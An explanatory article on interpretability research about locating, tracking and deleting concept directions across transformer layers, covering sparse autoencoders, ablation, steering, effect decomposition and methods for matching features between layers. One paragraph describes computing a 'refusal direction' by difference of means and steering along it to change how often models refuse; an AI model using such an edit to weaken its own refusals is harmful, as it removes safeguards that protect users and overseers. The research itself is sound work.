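# Tracking a concept's features across the layers of a neural network, and editing it when later layers compensate

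## How a transformer holds a concept, and how researchers remove one

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector of numbers that represents each token. The model represents concepts such as "this is French" or "this request is harmful" somewhere in these numbers, which are called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, look for where the activations represent a concept. They commonly test a finding by deleting that part of the activations and observing the output.

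If a model still acts on a concept after a researcher tries to delete it at layer 12, the researcher may have deleted the wrong thing, or later layers may have made up for the loss. The first problem calls for a better search, and the second for edits at more layers, perhaps all of them. Telling them apart requires knowing how the layers combine and what a concept looks like inside them. It also requires defining "delete" and "effect", because researchers use each word in several senses, which give different results.

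### The residual stream

Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling of the stream before each part reads it.) The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and brings over a weighted mix of what it reads there, so heads are the only route by which information crosses from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself: it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and maps the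 result back to the original size.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP. Since no layer overwrites what came before, a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

The model then converts the final vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A normalisation step comes just before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, in which the logits are

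$$\pi = \frac{h_L}{\sigma(h_L)}\,G\,W_U, \qquad \sigma(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the vector's $d$ entries, $G$ is a diagonal matrix of learned gains, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one column per token. Only the division by $\sigma$ keeps the logits from being a sum over components. McGrath and colleagues therefore hold $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run, so that a component with output $a$ contributes exactly $aGW_U/\sigma$. This decomposition describes only that run, because actually removing a component also changes $\sigma$.

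### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A concept can lie along any direction in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out the coordinate axes. Even individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually work from the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that a concept corresponds to some direction $v$. The dot product $h\cdot v$ then gives roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of $v$ strengthens it. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in activation space that is active when the input has some property. Barez and colleagues judge the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, with known exceptions in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces.

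A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents them as nearly perpendicular directions, which causes features to interfere with each other. For example, if two features of unit length have a dot product of 0.1, an activation that contains only the first will also register on the second at a tenth of the strength, and deleting the second will reduce the first by 1%. A single loss of that size is harmless, but the combined effect may not be when thousands of features overlap. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Neurons that respond to several concepts do not prove it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can occur even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

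A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the features from the activations alone. It relies on the guess that any one activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. The encoder maps an activation $h$ to a much longer list of feature activations, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}})$, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$, usually with a constant vector added. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction that the feature writes when it is active. Training minimises

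$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

averaged over activations from a large body of text. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, the second penalises the total amount of feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets the trade between them.

Ideally, the penalty would count the active features, but that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Researchers penalise the size of the activations instead. Training could lower this penalty without increasing sparsity by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the decoder vectors at length one. Even then, the penalty pulls activations below their proper size. A newer variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

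Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but these names can mislead when the goal is to delete a concept. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on the token "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Switching off the "starts with S" feature would leave the concept intact on that word. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, and two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds often share fewer than half their features. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that an SAE's reconstruction is never exact in practice, so some of a concept may sit in the part that no feature covers. An SAE also covers only one layer, while the direction for a concept can change with depth.

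### Ablation, projection and steering

Ablation takes its name and its logic from lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers look at which behaviour suffers when a brain region is damaged. In a network, researchers replace a component's output or a feature's activation with an uninformative value, and the methods differ in which value they use. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of inputs, which removes what is particular to the present input and keeps what is always there. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input. Geiger and colleagues also list a version that adds random noise.

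Replacing a component's output with zeros is simple, but later layers may never receive such a value in ordinary use, so a drop in performance could come from the unusual input as much as from the lost information. Resampled values, taken from other prompts, are ones the component really produces, but they are noisy. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. On average, the ablated layer's contribution to the predicted token fell to about zero, but the results of single replacements varied considerably. The other prompt must also not favour the token being studied, or the replacement restores some of the information the experimenter meant to remove.

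All of this takes out a whole component. To take out one concept and leave the rest, researchers subtract from the activation its component along the concept's direction:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

With $h=(3,1)$ and $v=(1,1)$, the dot product is 4 and $\|v\|^2$ is 2, so removing the component along $v$ means subtracting $\frac{4}{2}v=(2,2)$, which leaves $(1,-1)$. A linear classifier may still find the concept along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, therefore fits a classifier, projects out its direction, fits another to the remainder, and repeats. Projection sets the component along a single direction to zero, so it has the same weakness as zero ablation. If the component along $v$ runs between 5 and 7 on ordinary text, zero is an extreme value, and setting the component to 6 would change the activation less.

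Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $\tilde h = h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the concept. Researchers often compute $v$ as a difference of means. For example, a "refusal direction" is the average activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the average on matched prompts that it obeys. Barez and colleagues report that interventions along this direction can strongly change how often models refuse. With an SAE, researchers can instead clamp a feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. The decoder vector then carries the change into the stream.

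Steering can push activations outside the range that any input produces. Geiger and colleagues give the extreme case of an activation that is the same for every input. Replacing it with its value from another input can never change the output, but adding a vector to it might. So a successful steering experiment shows that a direction can control the behaviour, but doesn't show whether the model ordinarily uses that direction.

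### Direct, indirect and total effect

Removing a component changes the output by two routes. Its own vector drops out of the final sum, and the later components, which read the stream, compute something different. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with definitions from causal inference. Let $Y$ be the logit of interest. Let $z$ be the component's ordinary output and $z'$ its ablated output; let $m$ be the ordinary outputs of everything downstream and $m'$ the outputs they would have after the ablation. Then

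$$\text{total}=Y(z',m')-Y(z,m),$$
$$\text{direct}=Y(z',m)-Y(z,m),$$
$$\text{indirect}=Y(z,m')-Y(z,m).$$

In an example network with two layers, one token position and no normalisation, the embedding adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and layer 1 adds 3. Layer 2 reads the residual stream and adds half of whatever layer 1 added.

| Run | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Logit | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
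| Ordinary run | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | |
| Layer 1 zeroed, layer 2 held at its ordinary value | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 (direct) |
| Layer 1 intact, layer 2 at its post-ablation value | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 (indirect) |
| Layer 1 zeroed, layer 2 free to respond | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 (total) |

The direct and indirect falls add up to the total because the logit is a sum of contributions. If layer 2 had ignored layer 1, the direct and total falls would both have been 3. In both cases the total fall is at least as large as the direct one. McGrath and colleagues expected to see this in a real model, because ablating a layer should destroy its own contribution and possibly disrupt later layers. Compensation is the opposite case, in which layer 2 would write more than 1.5 once layer 1 was removed. Later layers of real models sometimes respond this way.

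A component can directly affect a prediction only at the token where the model makes that prediction. Its output at an earlier token can reach the prediction only through an attention head in a later layer, so that effect is entirely indirect.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Much of the confusion about deleted concepts comes from conflating three claims: that researchers can read the concept from the activations, that the model uses it, and that removing it changes the output.

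A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, provided that the probe has not just memorised its examples. The standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. The preprint *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a stricter test to yes-or-no questions about the direction of cause and effect. The readout from the activations must recover the answer that the evidence supports and must flip when a minimal change to the question reverses the direction, while control readouts must stay at chance. The study then subtracts the accuracy of the model's own answers from the accuracy of the readout. A large positive difference means that the activations contain an answer that the model's output does not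 reflect.

Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention. In a test described in the preprint *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Yanai Elazar and colleagues found a concept's direction with a linear probe, removed it and measured the change in the model's performance. Other 2026 preprints report cases where a concept can be decoded but interventions do not show that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that all three variables studied can be decoded from models of nested brackets, but its causal evidence points to specific attention pathways rather than to the decodable geometry. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose next output depends on a state that the observer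 has to infer. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe recovered the correct belief about that state very well, but intervening on that belief failed completely. It failed even when the experimenters replaced the full residual vector, which covers every direction, so a badly chosen direction cannot explain the failure.

A change in the output after a concept is removed is weaker evidence that the model uses the concept than it looks. The preprint *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a model scores below chance on a forced choice involving a repeated name. A direction in the residual stream marks whether the name has appeared before, and was a plausible cause of the low score. If it caused the bad choices, removing it should have raised accuracy. Accuracy instead fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the experimenters removed the decoded direction once, and to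 0.230 when they removed four times as much. Removal can also damage neighbouring concepts, so careful studies repeat it with random directions for comparison. Geiger and colleagues observe that ablation at best establishes whether a model uses a concept, without showing how.

An unchanged output is just as ambiguous. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may still have been using the information, because a redundant copy or another pathway could have preserved the behaviour. For the edit at layer 12, the sensible first step is to probe the edited activations to see whether the concept is gone. If it is, the next step is to compare the edit's direct and total effects. A large direct effect with a small total effect means something downstream responded to the edit. A small direct effect is much less informative. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had almost no direct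 effect on the answer but large total effects, because nearly all their influence passed through later layers.

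## Whether a concept keeps the same direction at every layer

To delete a concept at layers 12 and 20, a researcher has to know which direction represents it at each layer. The simplest guess is that the direction is the same, since an early layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. How accurate this guess is depends partly on what counts as "the same feature" at two different layers.

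### Same direction and same inputs

Suppose a feature at layer $\ell$ has a direction $v_\ell$ of length one and an activation $z_\ell(t)$ on each token $t$. By the same-direction criterion, features at layers $\ell$ and $m$ are the same if the cosine similarity of their directions, $v_\ell\cdot v_m$, is close to 1. Perpendicular directions have a cosine similarity of 0. By the same-inputs criterion, the features are the same if $z_\ell(t)$ and $z_m(t)$ rise and fall together over a large sample of tokens, regardless of their directions.

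An MLP can make these criteria disagree. Suppose that after layer 5 every French token carries the vector $(1,0)$, and no other token does. A neuron in layer 6's MLP activates on this vector and writes $(0,3)$. French tokens then carry the sum, $(1,3)$, whose cosine with $(1,0)$ is only 0.32. The two vectors are different features if judged by direction but the same feature if judged by inputs, because both mark exactly the French tokens. A change of direction therefore need not mean a new concept. Feature drift is a change in a feature's direction from layer to layer while it continues to mark the same inputs.

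Because of the drift, the effect of an edit depends on the layer where it is made. Projecting out $(1,0)$ after layer 5 removes the French signal entirely, because the neuron in layer 6 then receives no signal. Projecting out the same direction after layer 6 leaves $(0,3)$, which is most of the signal.

Either criterion can mislead when used alone. The same-inputs criterion will treat two concepts that nearly always occur together as one feature, at least until someone tests text in which only one of them appears. An early attempt to follow features through a network also showed that one direction can represent different things at different layers.

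### One dictionary for all layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, assumed that a concept keeps the same direction at every layer. They learned a single sparse dictionary from the activations at all layers of BERT, a 12-layer transformer from 2018. For each dictionary direction and each layer, they averaged the 1,000 largest feature activations and plotted the averages against depth.

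The curves were fairly smooth. Directions for word-level meanings peaked early and then faded gradually. Yun and colleagues took this to mean that the network keeps a feature through the last layer while adding others. Directions for phrases and sentence patterns mostly peaked after layer 6.

The inputs that activate a direction could change from layer to layer, though. At layer 0, one direction was most active on the word "left" in any sense, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, its most active examples all used "left" as a verb, as in leaving a place. A classifier using only this direction's activation at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, about level with a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another direction marked unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" at layer 8, but at layers 4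 and 6 brackets and numbers were enough to activate it. Deleting either direction would therefore remove something broader at an early layer than at a later one.

Because the 1,000 strongest examples can be different tokens at each layer, these curves can't show whether a feature stays active on the same token across layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained one top-k SAE on the residual stream of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example and keeping the 32 largest feature activations for each. Most of their models came from Pythia, a family of small open models. The shared SAE reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on single layers.

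Most features were active at several layers when measured over 10 million tokens, but at only one layer on a single prompt. That layer could differ from token to token. The single-prompt result contradicted the expectation that a feature would switch on at some layer and stay on.

To put numbers on this, they treated a feature's activity on a token as a probability distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

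$$P(L=\ell\mid t,j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of this distribution is zero when the feature is active at one layer and grows as its activity spreads out. For example, a feature that is active only at layer 3 on half its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 0 on each token but 9 over all tokens. Real features showed a similar pattern. With tokens pooled, the average feature's variance was between 54% and 88% of the total variance over all features. It would have been 0% if every feature had been active at only one layer. The variance on a single token was about 1% to 10% of the pooled variance.

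In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, these percentages would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 layers for a feature over many tokens, and between a quarter of a layer and one layer on a single token. Lawson and colleagues also counted the layers where each feature was active on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. That count depends strongly on the threshold, so the variances are the better guide.

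A direction may be used at many layers but be active on a given token at only one, for several possible reasons. The token's representation may drift from one dictionary direction to another across layers, so that a different SAE feature activates. The top-k rule may also contribute, because a feature that keeps its direction but weakens as other features are added, as in BERT, can drop out of the 32 largest while still being present. Or the model may no longer be using the concept.

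In the first of two checks that bear on drift, Lawson and colleagues looked for near-copies of a feature, meaning pairs of decoder vectors with a high cosine similarity. Such a pair might be one feature learned separately for different layers, but they found few. The check would miss a feature that had turned by 70 degrees, because its two decoder vectors would have a low cosine similarity.

They then tried to undo the drift with the tuned lens, which learns one linear map (plus a constant) per layer to bring that layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates. If the layers differed only by such a map, features should have stayed active across more layers after the correction. On single tokens they did spread over somewhat more layers, but the pooled figure fell to between 37% and 41%, and the correction did not produce features that persist through the network. This is weaker evidence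 against drift than it may seem, because training fits the tuned lens to the model's final predictions, and a map that predicts the next token well doesn't necessarily align every concept.

Lawson and colleagues also found that whole activation vectors at neighbouring layers are fairly similar, more so in larger models. An individual feature can still change direction between layers. If it accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length, it can move to a new, perpendicular direction and leave the cosine between the two whole vectors at 0.99. A multi-layer SAE cannot represent this change because each feature has one decoder vector for all layers. A crosscoder can, because it is a sparse dictionary with a separate decoder vector for each feature at every layer.

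### How far a concept's direction turns

An SAE learns whatever features help it reconstruct activations, and these may not include the concept a researcher wants to edit. The researcher can instead choose the concept first and estimate its direction separately at each layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a single-author preprint, does this for 17 concepts, including negation, sentiment, deception and urgency, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The figures here are from its second version (August 2026), which corrects or withdraws several claims in the first.

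Language models wrote about 250 pairs of short passages for each concept. The two passages in a pair share a topic and a style, but only one expresses the concept. Let $\bar h_+^{(\ell)}$ be the average last-token activation at layer $\ell$ over the passages that express the concept, and $\bar h_-^{(\ell)}$ the same average over the others. The concept's direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference in means that researchers also use for steering, $\bar h_+^{(\ell)}-\bar h_-^{(\ell)}$, scaled to length one.

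A separation score measures how far apart the two groups are compared with the spread inside each:

$$S(\ell)=\frac{\|\bar h_+^{(\ell)}-\bar h_-^{(\ell)}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-^{(\ell)}\right)}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and the trace of each is the average squared distance of a passage from its own group's mean. When the score is 1, the two group means are about as far apart as a typical passage is from its own group's mean.

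This score often has several peaks when plotted against depth. In the companion preprint *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) cuts the curve at the low points between peaks, so that the regions together cover every layer. The 493 combinations of model and concept had an average of 2.21 regions each. In 113 combinations, a single region covered essentially the whole network, and 225 had two regions.

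Henry then compared the direction at the first layer of each region with the direction at the last. The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%, where the two directions were almost perpendicular. The average over concepts ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Some of that difference could be estimation error, since 250 pairs give only an approximate direction. To measure this error, Henry split the pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970 across seven models. This is the study's noise floor, the cosine expected if the direction had not turned, and 0.285 is far below it.

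At a cosine of 0.285, a direction estimated at the start of a region is nearly useless for editing at its end, because projecting it out there would leave 96% of the distance between the two group means. The early direction may still be intact in the stream, as $(1,0)$ was in the French example, but it is now a small part of the difference between the groups.

The gap between 0.285 and 0.970 probably overstates how much the direction turns. Henry measured the noise floor at the layer where the concept separates best, which gives the cleanest estimate. The first layer of a region is noisier, and nobody has measured the floor there. Henry acknowledges this but thinks the extra noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the floor is only 0.760 even at the best layer. The contrast between passages varies along many more axes in that model, and a stable estimate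 would need roughly 15 times as many pairs.

The mean cosine also depends on where the regions begin and end, because a concept's direction can turn further across a wider region. The largest turn between neighbouring layers is less sensitive to this. At the step where a concept turned fastest, its directions in the two layers had a cosine of about 0.62 on average, which is still a big change for one layer.

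It is harder to say whether a single feature changed direction, because Henry estimated each layer's direction independently and did not track features from one layer to the next. At the first layer, the last token of a passage has had only one round of attention to collect information about the rest. Lawson and colleagues point out that early representations probably encode mostly the token itself and its position, with the wider context coming later. The first layer's direction may therefore reflect small differences in how the passages end, while the last layer's reflects their meaning. In that case, the two directions would represent different signals rather than one signal that changed direction.

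The difference between the group means can change direction across layers even if each feature's direction stays fixed. Suppose two features with fixed, perpendicular directions $p$ and $q$ both respond to a concept. If the difference is $3p+q$ at one layer and $p+3q$ at a later one, the cosine between them is 0.6. This is one possible explanation for how the large rotations can occur even though some dictionaries have directions that are active at many depths. Distinguishing it from drift in the features themselves would require tracking $p$ and $q$ separately and checking which inputs each feature responds to.

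Henry also takes the absolute value of every cosine, reasoning that the sign of a direction depends only on which group gets the positive label. But the labels are the same at every layer, so a reversal between two layers would be a real change, and this method would count it as no rotation. The reversal wouldn't affect projection, because removing $v$ and removing $-v$ are the same operation. When steering, however, adding the early direction at a layer where the sign had flipped would weaken the concept instead of strengthening it.

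Whether a concept's direction stays stable from the point where the concept forms through to the output is unmeasured. Stability would make editing easier, and the first version of the preprint claimed it, but the second version withdraws the claim. The second version compares the direction at the end of a region only with the direction one layer later. The mean cosine is 0.828 over the 598 regions that have a later layer to compare, and only about half of the regions have a cosine above 0.85.

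Some evidence suggests greater stability in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Henry describes 2026 work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the model represents 171 emotion concepts with a geometry that is stable across layers, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones. But stable geometry may mean only that the angles between the concepts' directions stay the same, which would also happen if all 171 directions rotated together.

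## Matching features between layers and mapping how they flow

Henry's measurements leave open whether individual features change direction with depth or only the mixture of features changes. To find out, researchers have to follow individual features, and most do so with a separate SAE for each layer. The numbering of features in each SAE is arbitrary, so feature 300 at layer 12 has no special connection to feature 300 at layer 13. Feature matching pairs features at one layer with their counterparts at another. A researcher who has found a concept's feature at layer 12 can then edit its counterpart at layer 13 without searching for the concept again, if the two really are the same feature.

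### Costs and assignments

A matching method first assigns a dissimilarity score to every pair of features, one from each layer. The easiest score to compute is the squared distance between their decoder vectors. For vectors of length one, this equals $2-2\,(d_j\cdot d_k)$, so it falls as their cosine similarity rises. Computing it requires the weights of the two SAEs but no text.

The alternative is to run both SAEs over the same text and compare their activity token by token. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, a preprint, measure this with

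$$\rho(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}},$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. It is 1 when the two activations are always proportional and 0 when the features are never active together. The two costs put numbers on the same-direction and same-inputs criteria.

The next step turns costs into pairs. Suppose that two tiny SAEs have three features each, with these cosine similarities between decoder vectors:

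| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The simplest rule matches each A feature to its most similar B feature. A1 and A2 then both match B1, A3 matches B2, and B3 has no match. If every feature must have exactly one partner, there are six possible assignments. The one with the highest total similarity pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of $0.80+0.85+0.15=1.80$. Keeping the most similar pair in the table, A1 and B1, would lower the total to 1.35 at most, because A2 is not very similar to B2 or B3.

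A3 and B3 have a cosine similarity of only 0.15, an angle of about 81 degrees, and are paired only because both were left over. A one-to-one assignment always returns a complete set of pairs, even when some features have no counterpart. Anyone using a pair for an edit therefore has to check its cosine similarity first.

A set of $n$ features has $n!$ possible assignments, which is six for three features but too many to list for a real SAE. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955, finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly as $n^3$.

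### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, applied one-to-one matching to Gemma 2 2B and called the method SAE Match. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a published collection for that model, with about 16,000 features per layer. Each feature $i$ has a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Its activation equals the encoder's output when that output exceeds $\theta_i$, and is zero otherwise.

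Vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, and Balagansky and colleagues observed that the thresholds grow with them. Decoder vectors of length one don't reflect this growth. Before comparing features, the method therefore "folds" each threshold $\theta_i$ into the weights by dividing the feature's encoder weights and bias by $\theta_i$, multiplying its decoder vector by $\theta_i$, and setting the threshold to 1. If $\theta_i$ is 2 and the encoder's output is 6, the original SAE adds $6d_i$ to the reconstruction and the folded one adds $3\cdot(2d_i)$. The reconstruction is unchanged, but the decoder vectors' lengths now reflect the scale of their layer.

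The matching objective for the decoder vectors is then to find the permutation $P$, which sends each feature $i$ of layer $A$ to a feature $P(i)$ of layer $B$, that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\|\theta^A_i d^A_i-\theta^B_{P(i)}d^B_{P(i)}\right\|^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives terms in $\theta^2$ that are the same for every permutation, so the method in effect maximises the sum of $\theta^A_i\theta^B_{P(i)}\,(d^A_i\cdot d^B_{P(i)})$. Folding multiplies each cosine by the two thresholds, so a good match counts for more when the feature has a high threshold. The full method adds the same kind of term for the encoder weights and biases. Matching on decoder vectors alone worked about as well as the full method, but matching on encoder weights alone worked badly.

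To check the pairs, Balagansky and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge from their written descriptions whether matched features had the same, possibly the same or different meanings. Each experiment used about 1,600 such judgements. Folding improved the results, and pairs with a smaller distance were more often judged the same. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity of meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Chaining the permutations between neighbouring layers worked about as well as direct matching across a few layers, but worse across more.

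In the first layers, however, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. The average number of active features per token fluctuates between 59 and 141 over layers 0 to 4, and a one-to-one map cannot turn 141 active features into 59. When they picked SAEs with more even counts, the matching explained considerably more of the variance in the next layer's activations. But matching was also poor from layer 5 to layer 10, where the counts are nearly level, between 68 and 77, so uneven sparsity cannot explain all of the failure. The researchers also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make written descriptions a bad basis for comparison.

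Another test used the matching to skip a layer. The experimenters encoded the stream at one layer, relabelled each active feature as its match at the next layer, and decoded with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 on, skipping a layer this way barely hurt the model's predictions, but a single layer changes the stream only a little anyway. Decoding with the original layer's SAE, without any matching, explained more variance than the matched version in the early layers and about as much in the later ones. The test therefore gives little evidence that the matching captures anything about what a layer does beyond the similarity of the streams at neighbouring layers.

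Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match between layers. A new feature has no match in the previous layer, and explaining a feature that an MLP has altered may require more than the previous residual stream.

### Flow graphs

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and looked for each feature's origin in more places. They start from a feature in the residual stream after layer $L$, with decoder vector $f$, and compare it with SAE features at three points: the residual stream before the layer ($R$), the attention output ($A$) and the MLP output ($M$). The score for each point is the highest cosine similarity found there,

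$$s^{(P)}=\max_k\; f\cdot d^{(P)}_k,\qquad P\in\{R,A,M\}.$$

The three scores suggest where the feature came from:

| Previous residual stream | Attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Already present, then transformed in this layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

What counts as high or low differs from layer to layer. Several features can share a predecessor under this rule, so it can capture one feature splitting in two. But each feature is matched only to the most similar one in the previous stream, so the rule misses mergers of two residual features. Even so, it explained more variance than the one-to-one permutation when Laptev and colleagues used both to predict the stream at layer 15 from the SAE at layer 14.

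Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a flow map, which Laptev and colleagues call a flow graph. One starts from a feature at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B that marks terms from particle physics. Its ancestor at layer 7 scores 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurement, but only 0.30 with the previous layer's feature, which is about detecting dark matter. At layer 17, the scores are 0.79 for an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 for the previous residual feature, and the descriptions shift from experiments towards theory. Laptev and colleagues think the MLP added meaning to an existing feature at layers 7 and 17. Between those layers, the feature is mostly carried over.

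The weak links deserve more suspicion, because a search for the highest cosine always returns something, so a chain never ends by itself. The particle-physics chain, for example, reaches a feature at layer 0 described as marking neglect or care in family relationships. For their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut a graph wherever the score with the previous stream fell below 0.5. That rule would end the physics chain at layer 17.

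They also checked whether features with similar directions tend to be active together. They took 250 samples from each of four text collections, including web pages, children's stories and Python code, and picked 5 random tokens per sample. For every active residual feature, they recorded which of its matched predecessors were active on the same token. Features whose predecessor was active at a given point tended to have higher similarity scores there. But the largest group in Gemma had no active predecessor, and the same feature often changed groups from one token to another. A label such as "new" therefore describes a feature's behavior on one token better than it describes the feature in general.

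The groups were unstable up to about layer 5. From layer 16 on, a growing share of features came from the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. Few features had an attention predecessor in Gemma, but many did in Llama Scope, a similar collection of SAEs for a Llama model. Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs for Gemma because the published ones take a vector of a different size as input. They suspect that their SAEs were not good enough.

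### Switching off a feature's predecessor

If a predecessor gives rise to a feature, removing the predecessor should switch the feature off. Laptev and colleagues tested this on 5 random tokens from each of 35 web texts, at layers 6, 12 and 18, for about 13,000 active features in all. They multiplied the predecessor's activation $a$ by its decoder vector $d$, subtracted $a\,d$ from the vector at the point where the predecessor sits, and ran the rest of the layer. They then counted how often the target feature's activation fell to zero, and measured the relative fall, $1-z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$.

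Removing the most similar predecessor switched off the target far more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar, so the top match carries causal information. But part of this effect is geometric. If the predecessor in the previous stream has activation 5 and a cosine of 0.9 with the target's decoder vector, subtracting it lowers the component along that vector by 4.5 before the layer computes anything. The target's encoder direction is usually similar to its decoder vector, so removing a strong match is almost guaranteed to cause a large drop in the target's activation.

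When a target feature had several active predecessors, removing one of them had less effect than when the target had only one, and in most cases the target switched off only after the experimenters had removed all of them. Even with every matched predecessor removed, the target was about as likely to stay on as to switch off. Some of its causes must therefore lie outside the graph, perhaps in less similar features or in what attention brought from other tokens. So deleting a concept's feature at layer 12 may well leave its successor at layer 13 active, even when the two are correctly matched.

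### Comparing contexts across distant layers

Decoder vectors become less comparable as the layers get further apart, so Laptev and colleagues chain short steps between nearby layers. However, one wrong step in the chain misdirects everything before it. The preprint *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) therefore describes a feature by the contexts in which it is most active instead of by its decoder vector.

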